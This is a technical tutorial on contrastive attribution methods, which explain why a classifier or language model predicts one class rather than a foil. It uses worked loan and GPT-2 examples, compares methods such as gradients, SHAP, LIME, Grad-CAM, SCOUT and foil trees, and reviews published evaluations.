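A language model computes a logit for each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so explaining one logit leaves most comparisons between tokens unexplained. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example of GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last token before the prediction, here "from". That word helps explain why a verb ending in "-ing" comes next, but not why the verb is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". The contrastive scores highlight "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking".

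A language model represents each token as a vector of numbers, $x_i$. The gradient for a token therefore contains one slope for each number in its vector. For the margin it is

$$g_i = \nabla_{x_i}\big(z_P(x) - z_Q(x)\big)$$

Yin and Neubig use this gradient to define two contrastive scores, and add a third based on erasure:

$$\text{Contrastive gradient norm:} \quad \|g_i\|_1$$

$$\text{Contrastive gradient times input:} \quad g_i \cdot x_i$$

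$$\text{Contrastive erasure:} \quad \big(z_P(x) - z_P(x_{\setminus i})\big) - \big(z_Q(x) - z_Q(x_{\setminus i})\big)$$

The L1 norm, $\|g_i\|_1$, adds up the absolute values of the slopes. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in the token's vector and adds up the products. Erasure replaces the token's vector with zeros and measures how far the margin falls.

Suppose a token has the vector (2, −1). Its slopes are (0.5, 1.5) for the "barking" logit and (0.5, −0.5) for the "crying" logit, and subtracting the second from the first gives $g_i$ = (0, 2). The contrastive gradient norm is 2, so the margin is sensitive to this token, but the norm doesn't show which word the token pushes the prediction towards. Gradient times input is 0 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = −2, so by this measure the token pushes it towards "crying".

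For erasure, suppose the logits are 6 for "barking" and 5 for "crying", and erasing "dog" lowers them to 3 and 4.5. The score is (6 − 3) − (5 − 4.5) = 2.5, and the margin falls from 1 to −1.5. A high score shows only that erasing the token makes the fact less likely relative to the foil, although Yin and Neubig describe it as a sign that the foil becomes more likely and the fact less likely. If erasing a token raised the "barking" logit by 1 and the "crying" logit by 3, the score would be +2 even though both logits rose.

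### When both routes give the same scores

Subtracting two lists of scores is equivalent to attributing the margin if the method is linear in the output:

$$\phi_i(z_P - z_Q) = \phi_i(z_P) - \phi_i(z_Q)$$

Gradients meet this condition because subtracting the gradients of two outputs gives the gradient of the difference between the outputs. Gradient times input also meets it because it multiplies both gradients by the same input value. Integrated Gradients does too, because it averages both gradients over the same points and multiplies the averages by the same distance from the baseline.

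We can check this for Integrated Gradients with the product from the earlier examples. Let the fact's logit be $x_1 x_2$ and the foil's $2x_1$, with the input (2, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). The scores are (3, 3) for the fact and (4, 0) for the foil, and subtracting them gives (−1, 3). If we attribute the margin $x_1 x_2 - 2x_1$ directly, the slope for $x_1$ rises from −2 to 1 along the line from the baseline to the input and averages −0.5, so its score is −0.5 × 2 = −1. The slope for $x_2$ averages 1, so its score is 1 × 3 = 3. These scores match the subtracted ones and add up to the margin of 2.

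Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, show why the condition also holds for methods that remove features. They list the model's outputs for every possible set of present features in a vector $v$, which has $2^d$ entries for $d$ features. The attribution scores are then

$$\phi = Av$$

where the table of weights $A$ depends on the method but not on the model or the class. Erasure, for example, gives a weight of 1 to the output with all features present, −1 to the output without the feature in question, and 0 to every other output. Since the weights are the same for the fact and the foil,

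$$A(v_P - v_Q) = Av_P - Av_Q$$

This holds whether SHAP fills in missing features independently or conditionally, provided that it uses the same replacement values for both classes.

LIME's linear formula has a similar property. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) analyses the version for tables of data and gives the coefficients, without a penalty, as

$$\hat\beta = (Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W y$$

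Each row of $Z$ records which features are on in one altered input, $W$ contains the weights of the altered inputs, and $y$ lists the model's outputs. If both classes use the same samples, only $y$ differs between them, so subtracting one class's coefficients from the other's gives exactly the coefficients for the difference in outputs. This also holds with LIME's default penalty on large coefficients, as long as its strength is the same for both classes. However, LIME commonly explains probabilities, so the user has to supply logits to explain the margin.

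The other settings must match too. Choosing a separate baseline for each class to bring its logit close to 0 could result in two different baselines, and the difference in scores would then reflect the change in baseline as well as the change in output. Separate random samples for SHAP or LIME would add noise to the difference. Every run of the model produces all the logits, so you can easily avoid this noise by using the same set of runs for both classes.

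Some methods designed for language models are linear in the output because they trace information through the network in the same way for every class. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, first work out how much each vector inside the network adds to a logit, and then divide that amount among the input tokens according to each token's share of the vector. In their example, two vectors add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time", and the word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it contributes 5 + 1 = 6. If the same vectors added 6 and 8 to a foil's logit, "upon" would contribute 3 + 2 = 5 to the foil and 6 − 5 = 1 to the margin. Attributing the margin directly also gives ½ × 4 + ¼ × (−4) = 1, because the shares don't depend on the class.

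When the routes agree, convenience can settle the choice. Keeping a separate list for each class lets the user switch foils without running the method again. Attributing the margin takes one backward pass instead of two, which matters for long prompts. Tan and colleagues take this second route with AttnLRP. A language model computes a token's logit by multiplying its final internal vector $h$ by a weight vector for that token, so the margin is

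$$z_P - z_Q = h \cdot (w_P - w_Q)$$

A program can subtract the weight vectors and then treat the margin as one more output.

### When subtraction gives a different answer

Norms discard the direction of a gradient, so we have to subtract the gradients before taking the norm. Suppose a token's gradient is (1, 0) for the fact and (0, 1) for the foil. Each has an L1 norm of 1, so subtracting the norms gives 0, as if the token had no influence on the margin. But the difference of the gradients is (1, −1), which has an L1 norm of 2. Subtracting norms can miss a token's influence on the margin entirely, as it does here, but it can never overstate that influence.

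Taking absolute values before subtracting causes the same problem. In the loan example, missed payments score +3.0 for "decline" and −2.5 for "approve". Without the signs, the difference shrinks from 5.5 to 0.5, and missed payments rank below account age, which scores 0.7.

Rescaling the lists separately can even reverse a sign. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, define contrastive attributions as the fact's scores minus the foil's. For Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, however, they first divide each list by its own L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared scores. In the loan example, these norms are about 3.24 for "decline" and 2.87 for "refer":

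| Decline rather than refer | Income | Missed payments | Account age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction | −0.1 | +0.2 | +1.8 | 1.9 |
| Each list rescaled first | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.58 | 0.50 |

After rescaling, missed payments seem to favour "refer" because they make up a larger share of the smaller list, and the scores no longer add up to the margin. We therefore can't infer from the results Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh report for these two methods how well attributions of the margin would have done. Subtracting heatmaps creates the same problem if software has stretched each one to fill the same colour range.

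In Grad-CAM, the weighted sum of feature maps is linear in the output, but the final ReLU is not. Suppose the sum at one position is −1 for the fact and −3 for the foil. ReLU turns both into 0, so the finished maps show no difference there, although the position adds 2 to the contrast. Subtracting before the ReLU, or leaving the ReLU out, keeps this difference.

LIME's feature selection can remove the feature that matters most to the contrast. If LIME kept only the strongest feature for each class in the loan example, both lists would contain only missed payments. Subtracting the scores would give missed payments about 0.2 and omit account age. If LIME explained the margin instead, the same selection would keep account age.

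Whether layer-wise relevance propagation passes the test depends on its rules. The ε-rule divides relevance in proportion to contributions, so subtracting the foil's scores from the fact's gives the same result as attributing the margin directly, apart from the tiny effect of ε. The two results can differ under a rule that passes relevance only to positive contributions. Suppose two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to the fact's logit, and 1 and 2 to the foil's. Subtracting the scores gives (2, −1). If we attribute the margin as a single output, the neurons contribute 2 and −1, for a total of 1, and the rule assigns all of it to the first neuron. The result is (1, 0), which omits the second neuron's support for the foil.

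| Method | Do both routes agree? | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | Yes | Keep the signs |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Use the same baseline and steps |
| Erasure, SHAP | Yes | Use the same replacement values and samples |
| LIME | Yes, without feature selection | Use logits and the same samples, weights and penalty |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | For some rules | Attribute the margin directly if a rule treats positive and negative contributions differently |
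| Gradient norms, absolute values | No | Subtract the gradients or signed scores first |
| Separately rescaled lists | No | Rescale after subtracting, if at all |
| Grad-CAM | Not after its final ReLU | Subtract before the ReLU |

### Evidence for the fact and against the foil

A positive difference can arise in several ways. Account age scores +1.8 in the contrast between "decline" and "refer" because it adds 1.2 to the first logit and subtracts 0.6 from the second. A feature that scored 0 for "decline" and −1.8 for "refer" would have the same difference, but would only be evidence against the foil. A feature that scored +5.0 and +3.2 would also have the same difference while supporting both outcomes, and one that scored −1.0 and −2.8 would have it while counting against both. An explanation should therefore show the two original scores next to the difference. The bank could then tell the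 applicant that her account age counted towards declining the application and against referring it.

Rathi answers "why P, not Q?" by listing the features with positive SHAP scores for P and those with negative SHAP scores for Q. For one iris, petal width was the main reason given for the predicted species, and petal length was the main reason given against the other. Because this method doesn't subtract one set of scores from the other, it can mislead when a feature supports both classes. In the loan example, missed payments would be listed first among the reasons for "decline", and nothing would show that they support "refer" almost as strongly. The differences are a better guide to which features to mention, and the two original scores help to explain each one.

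The original scores need some caution, because adding the same function to every logit changes them without affecting their difference. If every logit included an extra 0.6 from account age, the feature's scores would change from +1.2 and −0.6 to +1.8 and 0. Account age would then count only as evidence for "decline" and no longer as evidence against "refer", although every probability would be the same as before. The two scores therefore describe how this particular network computes its logits, while the difference also describes the probabilities it produces.

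### Whether fact and foil can share one input

Lipton's Difference Condition requires a cause of the fact P that has no counterpart in the history of the foil Q. A difference in attribution scores may not meet this condition. "Decline" and "refer" are possible outputs for the same application, so the young account is part of the history of both. If the events are the applicant's features, every feature present for the fact is also present for the foil, so no feature can satisfy the condition.

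Lipton's own discussion of David Lewis's choice between Monash and Oxford provides a good reply to this. That case also involves one person and two mutually exclusive outcomes, but the Monash invitation explains the choice as long as Oxford didn't invite him. A feature's contributions to two logits can be treated like the invitations. Account age raises the "decline" logit but not the "refer" logit, like an invitation from Monash alone. Missed payments raise both, like invitations from both universities. On this reading, the condition picks out account age, which also has the largest difference between its two contributions.

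The match is imperfect because the condition requires a corresponding event to be absent, while subtraction measures how much two contributions differ. A feature with scores of +5.0 and +3.2 gets the same difference as account age, even though it also raises the foil's logit substantially. We could count the extra 1.8 as an event of its own, but the condition is unclear on whether that is allowed. It is also unclear whether a feature that only lowers the foil's logit counts as a cause. It does not cause the high logit for "decline", but it may cause the decision to decline, since the model chooses the class with the highest logit.

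Lipton accepts that something can make the difference even when there is only one case. For example, a field can explain why a particle passing through it changed direction instead of going straight on, even with no second particle for comparison. For such cases he suggests imagining a counterfactual in which the foil occurred, holding fixed whatever the fact and the foil have in common, and asking what would have been different earlier. Subtraction is similar only in that equal contributions cancel. It uses no case in which the model refers the application. In the additive version of the loan model, account age contributes 1.8 points to the margin, yet returning it to the baseline would not change the decision. A large difference in scores therefore doesn't show that the feature made the difference between the two decisions.

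A second applicant can fill this gap by serving as the baseline. *The Explanation Game* (2019) recommends choosing reference inputs to suit the question, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also discusses ways to read Shapley values as contrastive statements. Attributing the margin against such a baseline compares both the inputs and the outputs, and for a complete method the scores then add up to

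$$\big(z_P(x) - z_Q(x)\big) - \big(z_P(x') - z_Q(x')\big)$$

Suppose the bank referred a second applicant with the same income and missed payments but an older account, and her margin of "decline" over "refer" was −0.5. The scores must add up to 1.9 − (−0.5) = 2.4. Integrated Gradients, and SHAP with her values as replacements, give 0 to the two matching features and 2.4 to account age. The young account is present in one actual case and absent from the other, and changing that feature alone takes the model from "refer" to "decline", so it satisfies the Difference Condition as a cause of the model's decision. These scores answer the first applicant's request only if she wants to know why the model declined her application but referred the second one. If the applications had differed in several ways, the scores would again divide the difference in margin among those features, and a positive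 score for one feature would not prove that it could have changed the decision alone.

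## Choosing the alternative and contrasting with several classes

In the loan example, account age explained why the bank's model declined the application rather than referring it, while missed payments explained why the model declined rather than approved it. Someone therefore has to choose the foil before calculating any scores. If the applicant doesn't name one, the bank has to guess which outcome she has in mind or compare "decline" with several outcomes at once.

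### Which foil to use

A foil that the applicant names takes priority, however low its predicted probability. The model gave "approve" only 0.4%, but an applicant who expected a loan still wants to know why she didn't get one.

When the user doesn't name a foil, a common default is the runner-up, the class with the second-highest logit. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, argue that people usually want to know why a model chose apple pie over bread pudding, not over Greek salad. Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, also use the runner-up, but admit that it may not be the contrast the user wants. In the loan example the runner-up is "refer", so an applicant who expected approval would be told about her young account instead of the missed payments that kept her from being approved. It is safer to suggest the runner-up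 and let the user replace it.

After an error, the correct answer is usually the best foil. Wang and Wang's model labelled a photograph of a black-footed albatross as a northern fulmar, with probabilities of 73% for the fulmar and 22% for the albatross. The correct answer was the runner-up here, but if it had come fifth, comparing the top two classes would only have explained why the model scored one wrong answer above another. Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, used a similar comparison for people's mistakes. They taught people to tell two birds apart by treating the true species as the fact and the learner's wrong answer as the foil.

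*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) warns that if an explanation doesn't state the foil, readers may assume the wrong one. In an example from *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026), stripes explain why a classifier chose zebra rather than horse, but they don't help a reader who is thinking of tigers, which also have stripes. Writing "zebra rather than horse" next to the scores prevents this confusion.

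An implausible foil adds little to an ordinary explanation. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) used an image network with 1,000 classes, so each prediction had 999 possible foils. When the network labelled a dog a bull mastiff, the contrasts with "golf ball", "minibus" and most other classes highlighted the dog's face, much like the ordinary map for "bull mastiff". The contrast with "boxer", a similar breed, singled out the snout. A dog's features probably have little effect on the golf ball logit, so taking that logit into account barely changes the map.

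### Contrasting with every other class at once

Some people have no particular foil in mind and want to know why the model chose this class over all the others. Wang and Wang propose subtracting a weighted average of the other classes' scores from the fact's scores, and show that for gradients this is equivalent to explaining the fact's probability.

The derivation starts from the softmax formula. The probability of the fact, $p_t$, rises with the fact's own logit and falls as any other logit rises:

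$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_t} = p_t(1 - p_t), \qquad \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_s} = -p_t\, p_s$$

To get the gradient with respect to the input, we multiply each of these slopes by the gradient of the logit concerned and add up the results:

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1 - p_t)\,\nabla z_t - p_t \sum_{s \neq t} p_s \nabla z_s$$

Taking out the common factor leaves the weighted contrast in brackets:

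$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1 - p_t)\Big[\nabla z_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla z_s\Big], \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}$$

The other classes have a total probability of $1 - p_t$. Each weight $\alpha_s$ is one class's share of that total, so the weights add up to 1. One backward pass from $p_t$ is enough to compute the whole contrast, even with 1,000 classes.

For the declined application, the probabilities are about 86.7% for "decline", 13.0% for "refer" and 0.4% for "approve". The weights are therefore 0.973 for "refer" and 0.027 for "approve". The table applies them to the loan scores and compares the result with two simpler contrasts:

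| "Decline" contrasted with | Income | Missed payments | Account age |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top rival, "refer" | −0.10 | +0.20 | +1.80 |
| Both other classes, weighted | −0.12 | +0.34 | +1.77 |
| The plain average of both | −0.40 | +2.85 | +1.25 |

The weighted contrast is close to the contrast with "refer" alone because "approve" was never likely. The plain average gives "approve" half the weight, which makes missed payments look like the main reason. With many classes, averaging can have too little effect. Wang and Wang used a network that distinguishes 200 kinds of bird, and subtracting the average of the other 199 maps left the Grad-CAM map almost unchanged.

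Contrasting the top class with only the runner-up leaves out every other class. The maps for the two classes are then exact negatives of each other, as Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) also found in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. For one picture, Wang and Wang's weighted maps showed that the bird's head supported the third-ranked class, shiny cowbird, more than the top class, groove-billed ani. A contrast between the top two classes could not have shown this. The weighted contrast is therefore most useful when several rivals have substantial probabilities. If one rival has nearly all the remaining probability, the result is much the same as a contrast with that rival alone.

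The factor $p_t(1 - p_t)$ needs attention when comparing explanations of different inputs. It is 0.25 when the fact has a probability of 50%, but only about 0.001 at 99.9%. In the loan example it is 0.115, which shrinks the score for account age from 1.77 to 0.20. The order of the features stays the same, but a very confident prediction can look as if it had hardly any reasons behind it. Explaining the log-odds instead of the probability removes the factor:

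$$\log \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t} = z_t - \log \sum_{s \neq t} e^{z_s}$$

The gradient of this expression is exactly the weighted contrast in the brackets.

The equivalence doesn't hold for every use of Integrated Gradients. All three logits are 0 at the loan baseline, so "refer" and "approve" each have a weight of ½ there. The weights shift to 0.973 and 0.027 along the path to the input. Integrating the gradient of the probability uses the weights along the whole path, whereas subtracting finished lists uses only the final ones.

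### Contrasting with a group

The sum inside the log-odds formula also provides a logit for any group of classes $C$:

$$z_C = \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c}$$

The difference between two groups' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their total probabilities. To explain "why husky and not other dogs?", we can attribute the husky logit minus the logit of the group of all other dogs. For the declined application, the group "refer or approve" has a logit of 2.13, which is 1.87 lower than the logit for "decline".

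In *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) use group logits for pictures that contain several objects. In one example, a network's top classes were cello (84%), acoustic guitar (8%), banjo (4%), violin (2%) and electric guitar (1%). Cello and violin were competing labels for an object on the right of the picture, and the other three were competing labels for an object on the left. Contrasting "cello" with all the other four classes would mix two questions, where the cello is and why it isn't a violin.

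Their program therefore first subtracts one group's map from the other's, which locates each object, and then contrasts each class with the rest of its group. Between "cello" and "violin", the large lower body supported "cello" and the middle of the strings supported "violin".

Xie and colleagues form the groups by running the network on its training pictures and recording which classes often appear together among its top predictions. This can group visually similar things, like screwdrivers and syringes, that a dictionary-based hierarchy would keep far apart. It also groups keyboards with computer mice, because they tend to appear in the same pictures. A developer has to build the groups only once for each network, but doing so requires running the network on every training picture. This makes sense for cluttered pictures but is unnecessary when all the top classes refer to the same object.

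In a user study, Xie and colleagues showed people two maps and asked them to match each with the right label. Among 60 postgraduates with experience of image models, those who saw the two-stage maps were right 83% of the time, compared with 45% for those who saw ordinary maps. Among 60 first-year students without such experience, the figures were 75% and 40%. The study didn't include direct subtraction without groups, so it supports showing a contrast but doesn't measure how much the first stage adds.

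### Multiplying and projecting maps

SCOUT combines three maps by multiplying them. The first map shows the regions that support the fact. The second is the complement of the foil's map, which Wang and Vasconcelos get by subtracting every value from the map's maximum, so regions that matter to the foil get low values. The third shows the regions that make the classifier confident. At each position $(i,j)$ the score is

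$$d_{ij} = a_{ij}^{\text{fact}} \times \Big(\max a^{\text{foil}} - a_{ij}^{\text{foil}}\Big) \times a_{ij}^{\text{confidence}}$$

Wang and Vasconcelos added the confidence map because it is usually sharper than the maps for two similar classes, which often both cover the whole object. They then take a picture of the foil class, swap the roles of the two classes and repeat the calculation. The user sees both pictures, for example a Laysan albatross and a sooty albatross, each with the throat and bill highlighted. The two species differ in the colour of those parts, which would be hard to tell from one picture.

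SCOUT's multiplied scores do not divide the margin among positions. Suppose two positions have the same confidence value and the foil's map has a maximum of 4. One position scores 5 for the fact and 4 for the foil, so SCOUT gives it 5 × (4 − 4) = 0. The other scores 1 for the fact and 0 for the foil, so it gets 1 × (4 − 0) = 4. Subtraction would give both positions a score of 1. Xie and colleagues compared multiplication with subtraction on two networks, using two attribution methods and two quality measures, and subtraction did better in all eight comparisons.

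SCOUT's main advantage is that it is much faster than an earlier method of producing such pairs, which searched exhaustively for matching regions in the two pictures. On one network, SCOUT processed 26.5 pictures per second, while the search processed 0.02. In the bird-teaching experiment, learners who had been unable to name either of two warblers reached 95% accuracy after training with SCOUT's highlights, compared with 77% for those who saw the whole pictures and 60% for those who saw random highlights. Nobody trained with ordinary attribution maps, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the contrast. SCOUT is worth considering for teaching people to recognize things, where the second picture is valuable, but subtraction is better for explaining one margin.

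*CASE* (2025) handles a set of foils by averaging their gradients and removing from the fact's gradient everything that lies along the average:

$$\gamma^{\perp} = \gamma - \frac{\langle \gamma, \bar\gamma \rangle}{\|\bar\gamma\|^2 + \epsilon}\, \bar\gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ is the fact's gradient, $\bar\gamma$ is the foils' average gradient and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The formula is meant to keep only features unique to the fact, but it also removes features on which the classes disagree. Suppose the fact's gradient is (2, 1) and the foils' average is (−1, 0), so the first feature raises the fact's logit and lowers the foils' average logit. Subtracting the foils' average from the fact's gradient gives (3, 1), while this projection gives (0, 1), which drops the most contrastive feature. Subtraction is therefore the better choice for a user who wants to know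 why the model preferred P to Q.

### Contrasts inside the network

Jacovi and colleagues also use a projection, but theirs keeps the whole margin. Since the margin is the final internal vector $h$ multiplied by the difference between two weight vectors, $u = w_P - w_Q$, this one direction contains everything that separates the two classes. Projecting $h$ onto this direction gives

$$C(h) = \frac{u u^\top}{u^\top u}\, h$$

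Suppose $h$ is (3, 1) and the weight vectors are (2, 1) for the fact and (1, 1) for the foil. The logits are 7 and 4, and $u$ is (1, 0). The projection turns $h$ into (3, 0), which lowers the logits to 6 and 3 and leaves the margin at 3. The second number in $h$ added 1 to both logits, so it was irrelevant to the contrast.

The projection never changes the margin, so masking a word has the same measured effect on the fact relative to the foil whether or not the projection is applied. Contrastive erasure is therefore enough for someone who only wants to rank words. The projection is useful for studying the part of $h$ that separates two classes, and it requires access to the last layer.

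Jacovi and colleagues also reversed the usual procedure by choosing a feature and asking which foil it counted against. They studied a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second ("entailment"), contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Such models often predict entailment when all the important words of the second sentence also occur in the first. They removed information about this overlap from $h$ and measured the drop in the fact's share of the combined probability of fact and foil. For predictions of entailment, the share fell by 43 percentage points against "neutral" but by less than 1 point against "contradiction". The model therefore used the overlap almost entirely to rule out "neutral". Removing a concept requires examples labelled for that concept, which is worth the effort when a developer already suspects a particular shortcut.

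Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, find the concepts automatically. They run an image network on pictures of one class and break its internal activations into ten recurring patterns, which serve as the concepts. For a new picture, they measure how strongly each pattern is present and use Integrated Gradients to divide the margin among the patterns, with the absence of all ten as the baseline. If only a linear layer lies between the patterns and the logits, each pattern's share is its strength multiplied by its effect on the margin.

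They then separate each pattern's effect on the fact's logit from its effect on the foil's, which distinguishes three cases. A shared effect moves both logits in the same direction, so it partly cancels out, as with missed payments in the contrast between "decline" and "refer". A one-sided effect moves only one logit. A directly contrastive effect raises one logit and lowers the other, as account age does.

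The network often confused beagles with English foxhounds. Several patterns had large effects shared by both classes, and one pattern from the beagle pictures favoured "foxhound" on balance. The network confused beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often, and more patterns raised the beagle logit while lowering the ridgeback logit or barely affecting it. The network seems to have had less evidence for telling beagles from foxhounds, which may explain the confusion.

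Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two highest-ranked patterns moved the margin further in the expected direction than removing two at random. But ten patterns reproduce the network's activations only approximately, so Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of the scores. The patterns have no names, so users must look at example pictures to guess what they represent. A contrastive map is quicker for one puzzling prediction, while the patterns are more useful to a developer who wants to know why a network keeps confusing the same two classes.

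### Foil trees

Van der Waa and colleagues use a surrogate model instead of attribution scores. They sample and weight inputs much as LIME does, but train a small decision tree to separate the foil from everything else. The method finds the leaf that contains the original input and the nearest leaf that predicts the foil. It then reports the conditions on the path to the foil's leaf, starting where that path splits from the path to the input's leaf.

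Suppose a bank's model approves everyone without missed payments. It refers applicants with missed payments if their account is at least two years old and declines them otherwise. Among the sampled applicants, half have missed payments and a fifth have accounts less than two years old, and the two features are independent. A declined applicant asks, "Why decline, not refer?" A tree trained to recognize "refer" will first split on missed payments and then on account age. The applicant's path differs from the path to "refer" only at the second split, so the answer is that the account would have to be at least two years old.

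A referred applicant with missed payments asks, "Why refer, not decline?" The program now trains a tree to recognize "decline", which splits first on account age. The applicant's path and the path to "decline" separate at that split, so the answer lists both conditions for "decline": an account younger than two years and at least one missed payment. Listing the second condition is misleading because the applicant already meets it. Attributing the margin for one input avoids this problem, since swapping fact and foil only reverses the signs.

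A foil tree gives thresholds that attribution scores lack, and it needs only the model's labels. In tests on three small datasets, explanations averaged 1.33 conditions and took about a tenth of a second or less to generate. The trees agreed well with the models (average F1 score 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), but in some cases they found no difference between fact and foil. The nearest foil leaf may also cover few cases or classify them badly. Foil trees suit tables with a modest number of meaningful columns, provided that someone runs the original model on an input that meets the reported conditions before presenting them as a way to get the other outcome.

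### A reference group of inputs

When a declined applicant asks how her application differed from successful ones, the alternative is a group of inputs. A single successful applicant might be unusual, so it is safer to compute SHAP scores against the whole group. These are the average of the scores against each member. *The Explanation Game* gives the example of a student whose essay gets a B+ from grading software. The essay should be compared with essays that got an A−, not with all essays.

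In one test, a model gave a high-income borrower a 28% risk of default, too high for a loan. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 10 percentage points, while income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio contributed almost nothing. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants only, recent accounts contributed 11 points, the debt-to-income ratio 3, and income and credit score 2 each. The group of all applicants included many others who were rejected and may have had similar problems. The earlier comparison of margins could likewise use a group of referred applicants instead of a single one. *DiffCAM* (2025) offers a similar choice of reference group for saliency maps.

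Averaging a feature's scores over a group of references can hide large effects. When a model predicted 210 bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average score of only 3 because its positive and negative scores cancelled out. Yet it had the largest score of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. *The Explanation Game* suggests sorting the references into clusters that produce similar scores and explaining each cluster separately.

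Small samples are unreliable too. With 100 references, the 95% confidence interval for the hour's score ran from −36 to 15, and with the full test set it ran from 0.0 to 5.1. Each additional reference requires more runs of the model, so a reference group is worth using when the user's question is about a group and the bank can run enough comparisons to determine at least the signs of the main scores.

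## How well contrastive attributions have performed in tests

Few researchers have tested contrastive and plain attributions on the same cases, which is necessary to find out whether the contrastive ones better answer "why P rather than Q?" Several recent tests ran every method in contrastive form, so they can show which method handles a contrast best, but not whether adding the foil (Q) helped.

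### Agreement with what people expect

Grammar provides convenient test cases because its rules often determine which earlier word should decide the next one. Yin and Neubig used pairs of English sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. A model that continues "Many teenagers were helping" with "themselves" rather than "herself" should rely on "teenagers". Yin and Neubig wrote rules that pick out the deciding word automatically, then checked how highly each attribution method ranked it.

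They tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which are tiny by current standards. One of their measures was the mean reciprocal rank. A sentence counts 1 if the deciding word has the highest attribution score, ½ if it comes second and ⅓ if it comes third, and the measure averages these values. This table averages their published results over 11 sentence patterns:

| Method | GPT-2, plain | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, plain | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
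|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.57 | – | 0.57 | – |

Random scores did quite well because the sentences were short. Adding the contrast improved every method on average, but only erasure on GPT-Neo improved much, and contrastive gradient times input on GPT-Neo did no better than random scores.

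The benefit of the contrast depended on where the deciding word stood. On GPT-2, the contrast improved gradient times input for seven patterns and made it worse for four. In those four, the deciding word usually came right before the predicted one, as in "Phillip was lifting this mouse", where "this" rules out "mice". Plain gradient times input tends to favour the last word, so it scored 0.98 on this pattern. When an adjective came in between, as in "this upset child", its score dropped to 0.35. The contrastive version scored 0.51 without the adjective and 0.45 with it, so it depended less on position. But 0.51 is still poor for a pattern where contrasting with the foil should have singled out "this".

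A high rank shows that an explanation agrees with a rule of grammar, not that the model used the rule. If GPT-2 chose "themselves" because of "Many" and not "teenagers", an accurate explanation would get a low rank. Results also depend on the underlying method. Ferrando and colleagues used the same kind of test and found that their methods, which trace information through the network, agreed with the grammatical evidence more consistently than gradients and erasure did.

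Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, found almost no difference between plain and contrastive attributions. They trained nine language models to classify texts and compared the models' attributions with words that people had highlighted. When the models sorted sentences into positive and negative, the plain and contrastive scores correlated above 0.99. We would expect this with two classes. If one logit falls by as much as the other rises, the scores for the margin are double those for a single logit.

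The foil should matter more with five classes. Eberle and colleagues used short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. They asked some people why a biography described a surgeon, for example, and others why it described a surgeon rather than a physician. People who were given a foil marked about four words, while those who weren't marked about eight. In one surgeon's biography, only the people without a foil marked "medical degree", which a physician would also have.

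The models' attributions didn't show a similar change. Plain and contrastive attributions agreed about equally well with both sets of human highlights. Across all five occupations, the agreement scores differed by at most 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These biographies may have been too easy to show a benefit from contrast. Every dentist's biography contained a word like "dental", which probably raises one logit far more than the other four and so ranks first with or without a foil. The comparison also considered only which words scored highest, so it would miss the change if "medical" lost half its score in the contrast but stayed near the top.

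### Predicting the model's choice

An explanation can disagree with people's expectations and still help them understand a model. Yin and Neubig therefore asked ten graduate students in machine learning to predict which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They used 20 pairs of easily confused words, such as "herself" and "himself". Each student worked on ten pairs, with 40 sentences for each pair and one randomly chosen type of explanation. GPT-2 was right in half the sentences, so students couldn't do well by always picking the correct word.

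The study produced 4,000 predictions, 800 for each condition:

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient times input, plain | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, plain | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 64.9% |

The contrast raised students' accuracy by 1.6 percentage points for gradient times input and 1.5 for erasure, which is 13 and 12 more correct answers out of 800. After adjusting for differences between students and word pairs, Yin and Neubig estimated the gain at 1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.050, at the usual limit for statistical significance. Students called contrastive erasure useful much more often than plain erasure, but this had little effect on their accuracy.

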